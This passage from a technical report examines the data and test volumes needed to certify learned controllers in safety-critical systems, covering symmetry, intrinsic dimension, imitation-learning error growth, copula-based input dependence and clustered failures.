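Errors in early steps carry over into later ones. If each of five steps can double the error it receives, the final error can be up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times the error of a single step. This factor does not change the rate, but it matters when there is a fixed error limit to meet.

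The developer does not have to know the pieces in advance, because a deep network can adapt to them. However, the guarantee is for the network that fits the training data best, which ordinary training may not find. *Conditional regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model* (2024) adds that many estimators for structured functions have no implementation that provably avoids exponential growth. So the theory makes it plausible that a network can learn from a realistic amount of data, but does not specify how much a developer needs to collect.

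### Symmetry

When an aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right, the correct turn is the mirror image. If a network has this symmetry built in, training it on either encounter also teaches it about the other.

In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) calculated the benefit of symmetry for kernel regression, a method that large neural networks resemble under some conditions. If a task has a finite number of symmetries, each example counts as that many examples, so left-right symmetry effectively doubles the data. But with 20 inputs and *s* = 1, doubling the data lowers the squared error by only 6%.

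The benefit is much larger when many parts are interchangeable. Ten identical vehicles can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and a controller that ignores the order needs that many times less training data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) notes that the reduction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs in such cases.

Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, also lower the dimension in the exponent. HCAS uses the same idea in its hand-chosen inputs. Describing two aircraft on a map takes six numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each. Since the right advice does not depend on where the encounter happens or which way north is, three numbers are enough: distance, bearing and relative heading. For *s* = 1, halving the error then takes 5.7 times as much data instead of 16 times as much.

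Building the wrong symmetry into a network can hurt its performance. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks to classify points on a ring where the correct answer alternated around the circle, in a pattern that repeated up to 12 times. Networks with the wrong rotation built in did worse than networks with no built-in symmetry. The experiment was also meant to measure how much data the right symmetry saves, but those results were inconclusive. The main estimate was close to the theory, but its more cautious error range included zero, and a rerun with finer steps in dataset size gave a negative value. This is one exploratory study of a toy task, but the danger is easy to see in aviation, where climbing and descending look like mirror images until the aircraft is close to the ground.

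### How many directions real inputs have

Real inputs fill very little of the space they could occupy. Three coordinates describe a train's position, but the train moves along a track, so its position varies in only one independent direction and has an intrinsic dimension of one. A set of inputs *S* is commonly defined to have intrinsic dimension *d* if the number of boxes of width ε needed to cover *S* grows as ε^(−*d*) as ε shrinks.

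Nagler and Langer proved that a deep network's error can shrink with more data at a rate set by the inputs' intrinsic dimension, up to logarithmic factors, even when the input dimension is much higher. Sensor noise moves readings slightly off the lower-dimensional set in every direction, so strictly speaking the noisy data have the full input dimension. Nagler and Langer's result on how well a network can approximate a function still holds as long as the noise is small compared with the detail the network has to resolve.

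To measure the intrinsic dimension, researchers usually compare the distances between neighbouring data points. In a set with *d* dimensions, the number of points within radius *r* grows as *r*^*d*. The more dimensions there are, the closer together the distances to the nearest neighbours become. If *T_j* is the distance from a point to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

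$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to well-known image collections. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had 150,528 values per image but an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 26 to 43, depending on the number of neighbours used. For handwritten digits, the estimate was 7 to 13. The researchers also checked the method on images from a generator with all but ten of its input variables fixed, and the estimates settled near ten.

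They then trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated images. The networks needed more examples when the number of free variables rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the images from 16 by 16 pixels to 256 by 256, with the free variables unchanged, made almost no difference. Real image collections showed the same pattern less clearly.

These figures are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual estimators, including this one, underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises. They also show that the intrinsic dimension of data cannot increase as the data passes through the layers of an ordinary network, yet the estimates often do increase in the early layers, so even comparing two estimates can be misleading.

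Low intrinsic dimension does not solve the problem by itself either. With *s* = 1, the classical formula gives 16,384 times as much data to halve the error for an intrinsic dimension of 26, and 5.9 million times as much for 43. Networks that learn from photographs must also benefit from smoother functions, small pieces or some other structure.

An estimate of intrinsic dimension can also mislead a safety argument when the data omit some operating conditions. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that intrinsic dimension is a property of the source of the data, not of a finite dataset. If a developer records only dry roads, the estimate leaves out whatever directions rain adds, and more dry recordings will not reveal them.

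### Small changes to the input

All these rates describe the average error over the situations in the training data, and a rare situation hardly affects that average. Liu and Feng note that in most research on unbalanced image data, the common cases are about 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. For dangerous driving situations, the ratio may be a million to one.

A controller can also fail on inputs very close to ones that it handles well, as the steering network did when the image became slightly darker. Learning to resist such changes can take more data than learning to be right on average. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model with two classes and *d* inputs. Each input is about +1 or −1 on average, depending on the class, plus noise whose size is proportional to *d*^(1/4). A single input is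 weak evidence of the class, but all of them together are enough to identify it, and a rule learned from one training example errs at most 1% of the time.

The weights learned from that one example are mostly noise. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the worst direction can move the weighted sum by about ε*d* × *d*^(1/4), while the true signal contributes only about *d*. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √*n*, so the signal wins once *n* exceeds roughly

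$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} .$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method can do much better. For a camera frame with 921,600 values, √*d* is 960. But the gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every input value is either black or white, rounding each altered value back to black or white undoes the attack, and one example is again enough.

In 2018 experiments, a network trained to resist small changes correctly classified 87% of ordinary photographs from a standard collection, but only 47% of altered ones. It had fitted the altered training images almost perfectly but failed to generalise to new ones.

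Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, studied smooth functions like those in the classical formula. The best achievable error under attack is the ordinary error plus a term that depends on the size of the alteration and the smoothness of the function. Below a critical alteration size, the extra term does not change the rate at which error falls as data is added, so by that measure robustness needs no more data. Above it, more data does not remove the extra error. The critical size shrinks as the dataset grows, because the ordinary error falls while the extra term stays the same.

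### Errors that grow along the way

A controller that learns by imitation trains on the states that the expert visited. Its small errors take it to slightly different states, where it has fewer training examples and may make larger errors.

Mistakes do limited damage when the learner chooses from a short list of commands. If it picks the wrong command with probability ε at each of *H* steps, and each mistake can at worst spoil the whole run, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most ε*H*². With 100 steps and an ε of 10^-4, the bound is one spoiled step.

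Steering angles and valve positions vary continuously, and a learner almost never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly. For some such systems, the error when the controller runs is at least proportional to

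$$\min\left(1.05^{H} n^{-s/k},\; c\right),$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *n*^(−*s*/*k*) is the achievable error on the expert's own data, and *c* is a cap that depends on how smooth the learned controller is. The system has *k* + 2 state variables.

Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten commands a second, 1.05^*H* is 131. Offsetting this takes 131^(*k*/*s*) times as many demonstrations. With *s* = 2, that is 131 times as many for four state variables and about 39 billion times as many for twelve. A longer run therefore greatly increases the extra data that each added dimension requires.

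The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system is stable without control and under its own expert, but either expert's commands would destabilise the other system. The learner could avoid instability by sending no commands, but it would then fail to imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, controllers that sent random commands or none at all performed worse than the learned controllers at first but better by the end.

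Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways to avoid exponential growth in error. The proof assumes a smooth controller that uses only the current state and has either no randomness or the same amount in every state. Controllers outside this class can avoid the problem, and in the simulations, carrying out four or eight commands before checking the state again helped. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. A table like the one behind HCAS has a similar advantage, because it gives the right advice even in states that a good pilot would avoid. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. The learner then needs to try out commands or get the expert's commands for the states it reaches.

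### Data that the controller has to find for itself

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, and its own commands determine which examples it gets. It has to explore by trying commands that do not currently look best.

For linear systems this is surprisingly cheap. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, measured regret, the total extra cost of learning while in operation compared with using the best linear controller from the start. Over *T* steps, the lowest achievable regret grows as

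$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of state variables raises it by 41%. The learner can reach this rate by following the best controller for its current estimate of the system and adding some random noise to the commands. The chains described by Tsiamis and colleagues are again an exception, since their regret can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

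Random exploration can fail badly in other tasks. If a controller has to choose correctly between two commands 20 times in a row before receiving any reward, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. With 40 choices, they succeed about once in a trillion. Simchowitz and Foster note that more careful exploration avoids this exponential growth in attempts when there are only a few possible states and commands. On a real reactor or aircraft, however, the operator cannot let the controller try every command, so data on the most dangerous states usually has to come from a simulator.

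## How much less coverage is needed when inputs depend on one another?

The count of *k*^*d* cells assumes that every level of one input can occur with every level of the others. In practice many combinations are rare or impossible. Snow does not fall on a hot day, and when a cloud covers the sun, all the pixels in a camera image get darker. How much testing this dependence saves is determined by why the inputs vary together and what the tester wants to claim.

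### Physical laws, correlations and hidden causes

When a physical law rules out some combinations of inputs, as the altitude bound for VerticalCAS does, the tester can delete those cells without weakening a claim of full coverage. A law that is an equation eliminates more cells, because each independent equation removes a dimension. The controller of the 33-bus electricity grid receives 33 voltages and 64 power flows. The voltage at the bus that feeds the grid and the active and reactive power consumed or produced at each of the other 32 buses determine all 97 readings, so the readings vary in at most 65 independent directions. Even with two levels per direction, that leaves 2^65 cells, or about 3.7 × 10^19.

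A correlation between inputs makes some combinations unlikely without ruling them out. Electricity demand in two neighbouring towns usually rises and falls together, but one can peak while the other is low. Such combinations stay in the grid of tests unless the tester has a reason to ignore unlikely events.

Inputs can also share hidden causes that the controller does not read directly. The camera image of an aircraft on a runway has thousands of pixels, but most of what they show follows from the aircraft's position and heading, the sun and the weather. The tester can divide these causes into cells instead of the pixels. The same low intrinsic dimension helps in training, even if nobody has identified the causes, but a tester must identify them to divide them into cells.

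Dependence among inputs does not change the number of random tests needed, because the inputs do not appear in the 3/*p* rule. It affects the choice of test inputs, which have to obey the same physical laws as the real inputs and contain the same combinations in the same proportions. For a camera, the tester has to sample the hidden causes of the images at the rates they occur in service, then generate the images from them.

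### Twenty correlated inputs

If two normally distributed inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their likely values form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal of a plot. The standard deviation is 1.38 along the diagonal and 0.32 across it, so the ellipse has 44% of the area of the circle that independent inputs would fill.

With *d* inputs and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the ellipse has one long direction, in which all the inputs rise and fall together. Its standard deviation is √(1 + (*d* − 1)ρ). The other *d* − 1 directions are differences between inputs, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) each. Compared with independent inputs, the volume of the likely region shrinks by the factor

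$$\sqrt{\bigl(1+(d-1)\rho\bigr)\,(1-\rho)^{d-1}} .$$

For 20 inputs and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^-9, or 1.3 billionths.

The number of tests does not simply fall by the same factor, because each direction needs at least one cell, however thin it is. Suppose the tester covers three standard deviations to either side in each of the 20 directions, which includes about 95% of all inputs, and lines the cells up with those directions. The table gives the width of a cell in standard deviations of a single input:

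| Cell width | Cells if inputs are independent | Cells at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 billion | 13 |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 14 million |
| 0.1 | 3.7 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^26 |

The likely region is 1.9 wide in each of the 19 thin directions. A cell of width 2 spans that completely, so only the long direction is left to divide. Cells of width 0.1 cut each thin direction into 19 pieces, and the task stays impossible although correlation has made it 700 million times smaller. In general a thin direction drops out only if

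$$6\sqrt{1-\rho} \le w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho \ge 1 - \frac{w^2}{36},$$

where *w* is the cell width. That takes a correlation of 0.972 for cells of width 1, and 0.9997 for cells of width 0.1.

The more sharply a controller reacts in directions where the inputs vary little, the finer the test cells must be. Correlation therefore does little to reduce the testing needed for a controller that compares readings from two altimeters, or estimates speed from two successive positions, because such a controller reacts mainly to small differences between closely correlated inputs.

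### What the tester may leave out

The 14 million cells in the table cover 95% of inputs. If every one of them were safe, the controller could still fail on the remaining 5%, because

$$p_{\text{fail}} \le p_{\text{inside}} + P(\text{outside}),$$

where *p*_inside is the probability of a failure inside the covered region. To leave out only one input in a million, the tester has to extend the region from 3 to about 5.45 standard deviations. With cells of width 1, the count then rises from 14 million to 13 trillion. A stricter claim thus uses up much of what correlation had saved.

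Correlation between inputs does not reduce the coverage needed if the claim is that the tests cover every combination, however unlikely. Stefani and colleagues argue that this holds for statistical models of dependence in general, because such a model assigns a probability to each cell but does not remove any. They would let a tester drop cells of negligible probability only if the certification authority accepts this weaker form of completeness. They also warn that a correlation in the data need not reflect a cause, so a constraint based on it may exclude situations that can happen. Without the authority's agreement, the tester can still use the model to find which empty cells are most likely to occur and fill those first.

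The argument is correct for that definition of completeness, but EASA's guidance calls for "the necessary level" of completeness and representativeness, which leaves some room for judgement. That judgement should depend on how well the probability of the omitted cells is known, and extreme combinations have the least data.

### The effect on random tests

Even a weak dependence can change a failure probability greatly. Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2017), in *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, simulated a truss, a framework of 23 bars that carries six random loads. It is not a controller, but it shows the effect clearly. The truss fails if it sags by 11 centimetres or more. The team kept the distribution of each load the same and changed only the dependence between the loads, with ten million simulations per version:

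| Dependence between the loads | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
| Weak correlation, extremes do not cluster | 3.4 × 10^-5 |
| Same correlation, extremes cluster | 5.0 × 10^-4 |

In both correlated versions, the rank correlation between the first load and each of the others was only 0.135. The average sag was 7.78 centimetres in all three versions, so comparing averages would have shown no difference.

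Suppose extreme loads cluster, but a tester draws each load independently to rule out a failure probability of 10^-4. The truss has a 64% chance of passing all 29,956 tests, although its real failure probability is five times that. If the tester drew the loads with the right dependence, the same number of tests would produce about 15 failures.

The model behind the table is a copula. It describes the dependence between inputs separately from the distribution of each one, by replacing every value with its percentile. If *F_i* converts input *i* to its percentile, the joint distribution is

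$$F(x_1,\dots,x_d) = C\bigl(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\bigr),$$

and *C* is the copula. The middle row of the table uses a Gaussian copula, the kind of dependence that normally distributed inputs have. Under it, the chance that a second load is extreme when the first one is shrinks towards zero as "extreme" becomes stricter. In the last row, that chance levels off at about 12%. Torre and colleagues find the clustering more realistic, since a heavy snowfall or a traffic jam loads many parts of a structure at once.

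Finding a single copula for many inputs is difficult, so a vine copula builds it from pairs. For three inputs, the joint density is

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\, f_2\, f_3 \cdot c_{12}\; c_{13}\; c_{23|1} .$$

Each factor *f_i* describes one input, *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ describe how inputs 2 and 3 depend on input 1, and *c*₂₃|₁ describes any remaining dependence between inputs 2 and 3 once input 1 is known. Each pair can have its own type of dependence, so extremes can cluster in some pairs and not in others. But *d* inputs need *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 inputs and 4,656 for the 97 grid readings.

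Engineers have to estimate all these pairs from data. When Torre and colleagues fitted a vine to 300 simulated observations of the loads, they got a failure probability of 3.3 × 10^-4, which is a third too low but far more accurate than the estimate that assumes independence. The test was fairly easy because a vine had also generated the observations. A sample of 300 also contains only about three values of each load above its 99th percentile, so it provides little evidence of how the highest loads depend on one another.

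Accounting for dependence also raised a risk estimate based on real flight data. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) estimates how often an airline's aircraft would run off the end of a runway. It uses a physical model to calculate how much runway is left when the aircraft stops, based on twelve factors that include headwind, landing weight, touchdown point and the delay before braking. For one flap setting on a dry runway, the estimated probability was around one in a million, and it rose when the factors were no longer treated as independent and a vine copula modeled the dependence between them. Nobody knows the true value, so the comparison cannot show which estimate is better. Höhndorf and colleagues consider the higher one more realistic because accidents usually involve a chain of unusual events.

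Xu, Karra and colleagues (2020) studied how much more demand an electricity grid could take before its voltages became unstable. In *Probabilistic Load-Margin Assessment using Vine Copula and Gaussian Process Emulation*, they used a vine copula to simulate correlated renewable power on a 57-bus test grid.

### Drawing representative tests for a train

A Bayesian network describes dependence through a diagram of influences. Each property of a situation, such as the season or the rainfall, is a node, and arrows lead to it from the properties that influence it directly, its parents. The probability of a complete situation is then

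$$P(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i) .$$

Each node needs a table with a probability for every combination of its parents' values. For something as varied as a railway, nobody could fill in and maintain all these tables, so Wiesbrock's method for automatic trains calculates them from overall frequencies and simple rules.

For example, suppose that 30% of a railway's operating hours are cold and that snow falls in 5% of all hours. If a program drew temperature and snowfall independently, 10,000 tests would include about 350 with snow in warm weather, a combination that cannot occur, and only 150 with snow in the cold. Adding the rule "no snow when it is warm" gives 500 tests with snow in the cold and none in warm weather, without changing how often it is cold or how often it snows.

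Looser rules about how inputs depend on one another leave more choices open. For example, an engineer might draw a curve of how temperature typically changes over the day. Many joint distributions fit both that curve and the overall frequencies of each temperature and hour, and Wiesbrock's algorithm picks the one that stays closest to the curve. A noise setting then weakens the dependence between temperature and hour. The engineer chooses that setting by judgment unless someone checks it against data. The truss example shows how much such choices can matter for rare failures.

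Wiesbrock also adds nodes for common causes that the train's camera does not record directly, such as the season and the time of day, which affect snow, fog and low sun. To create a test, the program draws a class for every node, for example a winter morning with snow on a regional line with tight curves. It then picks exact values within each class, such as the radius of a curve, for a simulator to use. In Wiesbrock's earlier experiments, even a rough statistical model gave significantly better results than choosing tests combinatorially.

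Wiesbrock takes the number of tests from a standard formula. If the limit is *p*₀ and the developer expects the true failure probability to be a lower value *p*, and both are small, the tester needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0 - p}\right)^2 .$$

Here α is the accepted risk of rejecting a good system, β is the risk of accepting one whose failure rate is at the limit, and each *z* is the matching value from the normal distribution. With a limit of 10^-4, an expected rate of half that and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 315,000 tests. This is about ten times the 29,956 passes because the system may fail a few tests and still be accepted.

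### When a fault breaks the correlation

A correlation measured in normal operation may not hold during a fault, which is when the controller matters most. Suppose two identical lines supply a town whose demand varies between 100 and 300 megawatts. A controller reads the demand *D* and the flow *F* on one of the lines. While both lines work, *F* is always half of *D*, so one reading determines the other. If the unmeasured line fails when demand is 140 megawatts, the measured line has to carry all of it, and both readings are 140. Each reading can be 140 in normal operation, but never at the same time.

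Training on normal data does not determine what the controller does next. Suppose it has to work out how much power the town needs. Every formula of the form

$$aD + (1-a)\,2F$$

gives the right answer while both lines work, whatever the value of *a*. After the fault, *a* = 1 still gives 140 megawatts, but *a* = 0 gives 280, twice the real need. Any number of random tests from normal operation would pass both versions.

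If the fault occurs in one situation in 10,000, about three of 30,000 random tests drawn from a correct profile would include it. A profile based on a year of records without such a fault would omit it, as would a vine copula fitted to the same records. A tester who deleted unlikely cells would also delete the fault.

The tester can avoid this by treating the fault as a hidden cause. It gets its own probability, and the readings come from the physics of the damaged grid instead of from past correlations. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) uses simulation in this way because real data on insecure grid states are rare. The program generates wind and solar power with realistic correlations, calculates which power stations would run, and then removes lines. After a line fails, the flow on another line is approximately

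$$F_{\text{after}} = F_{\text{before}} + \ell \, F_{\text{lost}},$$

where *F*_lost is the flow that the failed line was carrying and ℓ is the share of it that moves to the other line. In the example of the town, ℓ is 1 and the flow rises from 70 to 140 megawatts. This linear formula does not describe the voltages or the first seconds after the failure, so a controller that has to react to those needs a more detailed simulator.

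Each fault produces its own pattern of correlations. A grid with 200 lines can lose one line in 200 ways, two lines in 19,900 ways and three lines in 1.3 million ways.

To test a claim about the failure rate during faults, the tester can draw only situations that include a fault. This requires the program to fix one property and recalculate the probabilities of all the others, a step Wiesbrock describes for making sure that a train detects people of every skin colour equally well. Showing that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of fault situations then takes 299 passes. If one situation in 10,000 included a fault, ordinary random testing would need about 3 million tests to produce 299 fault situations.

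### Replacing pixels with their causes

A simulator can generate complete camera images from a few hidden variables. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) uses a flight simulator to test a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis down a runway. The network receives images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points. A simple controller then steers using these estimates.

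The network had learned from images taken at 9 a.m., and it succeeded on most runs between 9 a.m. and about 1 p.m. After that its success rate dropped sharply, because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. One cause, the position of the sun, had changed many pixels at once. A tester who divided only the aircraft's position and heading into cells, and ran every test in the morning, could have covered every cell without finding the problem.

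Gaps can also appear among causes that the tester has listed. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) examined a training set for the same task. The set covered ordinary runs from the start of the runway but none in which the aircraft entered halfway along. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so 29,956 random tests would take one simulator 62 days.

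A learned image generator can replace the simulator. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce images while a second, trained alongside it, learns to tell them from real ones. If the generator takes the aircraft's position as an input, a tester can analyse the generator and controller together as one system with a few inputs. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) object in *Bridging Dimensions* that nobody can guarantee how closely the generated images match real ones. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that a result for generated images also holds for the camera's images.

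### A simpler stand-in for the controller

Geng and colleagues instead replace the image controller with small networks that read the state directly, such as a position and a speed, and are trained to imitate the image controller's commands. Because these networks have so few inputs, existing software can calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach under a small network's control. The team then widens this region to allow for the difference between the two controllers.

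They measure that difference by sampling. From each of 60 random starting states, they run the system once with the image controller and once with its stand-in, and record the largest gap between the two runs. They then sort the 60 gaps and take the 58th smallest as the margin. If the next starting state comes from the same distribution, its gap has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that margin. This method, conformal prediction, makes no assumption about how the gaps are distributed. For *k* runs and an accepted risk α, the rank to use is

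$$\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The experiments used three standard control problems: keeping a pendulum upright, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The team divided the starting states into small cells, simulated ten runs from each to find out which were really safe, and compared their method with a purely statistical one that used the same data:

| Task | State variables | Safe cells certified, statistics only | Safe cells certified, with stand-ins | Certified cells that were really safe, with stand-ins |
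|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 66% | 79% | 99.9% |
| Hill car | 2 | 47% | 72% | 97.9% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 67% | 75% | over 99.9% |

These results used several stand-ins per task, each for a different part of the state space, because a single stand-in often imitated the image controller less well. A variant that compared the two controllers' commands instead of their paths certified only 27% of the safe cells for the hill car. When the team added random errors to the states the images came from, the share certified for the pendulum fell from 79% to 53%, but the certified cells were still safe.

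With this method, the number of sampling regions doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The pendulum needed 64 regions, and the cart and pole needed 625, with each variable divided into five intervals. The same division would give an aircraft model with 12 state variables 244 million regions. A 5% risk is also far too high for a safety-critical system, and lowering it to 10^-4 takes at least 9,999 sample runs per region.

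The method also assumes that each state always produces the same image, but the same position on the runway produces different images in the morning and afternoon. A margin measured in the morning does not account for the wing's shadow unless time of day is also a state variable.

### Images outside the learned space

If nobody can list the causes, a network can try to learn them from images. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which give its position in a latent space, and rebuilds the image from them. *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) divides the latent space into cells and measures how many combinations the tests include. The autoencoder can also turn any position in the space into an image, which can serve as a new test. The measurement does not depend on the controller, so it remains valid after the controller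 is retrained.

In Byun's experiments, tests chosen this way were about as effective as those chosen by criteria based on the network's internals, and they required far fewer resources. This is a modest result because those criteria are poor indicators of faults. The method also generated realistic images that made networks fail.

The latent space contains only the kinds of variation found in the training images. In another of the runway experiments, He and colleagues put a black square ten pixels wide on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most places it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it badly disrupted the steering. An autoencoder trained only on clean images could not reproduce the square, so tests from its latent space would never include one. The autoencoder might even assign a dirty image to the same cell as the clean one, and the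 coverage measure would then count the dirty image as a repeat. Stefani and colleagues point out a similar problem inside the controller's own network, where quite different inputs can end up close together and similar ones far apart.

Dirt is easy to add to the tests once someone has thought of it, because two numbers describe the position of a square of dirt. In a frame of 480 by 640 pixels, the square can be in 297,201 places. At three minutes per run, trying them all would take 1.7 years on one simulator. A coarser grid or a search would find the sensitive areas much sooner, but these shortcuts work only for disturbances that someone has listed.

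Checks during operation then have to provide part of the protection. He and Schumann add a monitor to the taxiing aircraft that continuously checks whether the active network meets its safety and performance requirements. If it does not, the monitor switches to a second network that may handle the situation better, or to a conventional fallback system if neither network is adequate. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it can detect a camera failure only if the failure affects the signals it checks.

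## How many more tests are needed when the tests resemble one another?

In the taxiing experiments, the wing's shadow stayed on the runway all afternoon. A tester who saw the network fail at 2:00 p.m. could reasonably have expected another failure at 2:05. The 3/*p* rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that tests are independent.

### Why failures cluster

A controller reads its sensors many times a second, and the readings change little from one moment to the next, so they trace a path through the input space. The inputs on which a controller fails often lie close together, for example wherever a low sun shines on a wet road. A path that enters such a region takes time to leave, and the controller may fail at every step until then. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, lists other reasons why failures cluster.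 A failure may corrupt data that the software keeps in memory, or it may be a sign that the computer is overloaded, and in both cases another failure becomes more likely.

Clustering matters because most machines can tolerate a few wrong commands but not a long run of them, as Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. The tracking software loses the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the car in 1% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance that 14 given frames would all be misses would be 10^-28. If 90% of misses are followed by another, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9^13, or about one in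 400.

### The Klotz model

The simplest model of clustered failures needs only two numbers. It comes from Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, where the example was rainfall. The first number, *x*, is the failure probability, and the second, λ, is the chance that a failure follows a failure. For the overall share of failures to stay at *x*, the chance that a failure follows a pass has to be

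$$\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x} .$$

If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do passes.

To pass *n* tests in a row, the controller has to pass the first and then avoid switching to failure *n* − 1 times. The tester can rule out a failure probability of *x* at 95% confidence once

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{3}{x(1-\lambda)} .$$

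For *x* = 10^-4 and λ = 0.99, that is about 3 million tests instead of 30,000.

The factor of 100 is the average length of a burst of failures, 1/(1 − λ). If one test in 10,000 fails and failures come 100 at a time, a burst starts about once in a million tests. A tester needs three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The same reasoning works for bursts of other shapes, as long as the bursts start independently.

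Clustering also changes the chance of completing a whole journey without failure. A journey of 10,000 readings lasts about 17 minutes at ten readings a second. With *x* = 10^-4 and independent failures, only 37% of such journeys would be free of failures. If failures came in bursts averaging 100 readings, 99% would be, because the same number of failures would fall on far fewer journeys. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn that assuming independence makes the estimated failure probability per test too optimistic, but can make predictions of how many missions will succeed too pessimistic.

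### Why effective sample size gives a different answer

Statisticians usually account for correlated data by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would estimate a rate equally precisely. In the Klotz model, the correlation between neighbouring tests is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda - x}{1 - x},$$

and between tests ℓ steps apart it is ρ^ℓ. Adding up these correlations gives

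$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

which agrees with the variance that *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach* (2015) derives for chains of this kind. For *x* = 10^-4 and λ = 0.99, every 199 tests count as one.

For a failure-free run, this formula would require 6 million tests, twice the correct number. An estimated failure rate depends on the number of bursts and their lengths, and the random variation in length roughly doubles the estimate's variance. If every burst lasted exactly 100 tests, the divisor would be about 100. A failure-free run has no bursts, so burst length does not affect the result.

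The two answers can differ by much more than a factor of two. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example about repeated attempts at a security task, and the same mathematics applies to controller failures. Two batches of controllers can each have an average failure probability of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 between any two tests of the same controller. In the first batch, the failure probability varies smoothly and is never zero, so every controller eventually fails a test. In the second, 47% of the controllers never fail, and the rest fail on 19% of tests. The effective sample size never exceeds ten in either batch, and treating it as a count of independent tests would suggest that 35% of controllers pass forever in both.

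### How doubt about independence limits confidence

The tester cannot estimate λ from a failure-free run, because such a run contains no information about how long bursts last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds the assessor's uncertainty about λ to conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs.

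Suppose the assessor is sure with probability θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most *b*. The assessor also admits a probability φ that the outcomes are positively dependent. In the least favourable case, all of that doubt belongs to a controller that just misses the target and has λ = 1. Each of its tests then has the same result as the one before, so it either passes the whole campaign or fails all of it. With *b* = 10^-4, it passes with probability 0.9999, whether the campaign has ten tests or ten million. After *n* passes, the guaranteed confidence is

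$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n + \varphi(1-b)} .$$

The table uses θ = 70% and *b* = 10^-4. It uses ε = 10^-5 in the first two columns of results and ε = 0 in the last, because the 70% there is confidence that the controller has no faults.

| Passes in a row | Independence certain | 5% doubt about independence | 5% doubt, possibly fault-free |
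|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| 38,000 | 98.6% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 93.3% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 41% | 93.3% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 93.3% |

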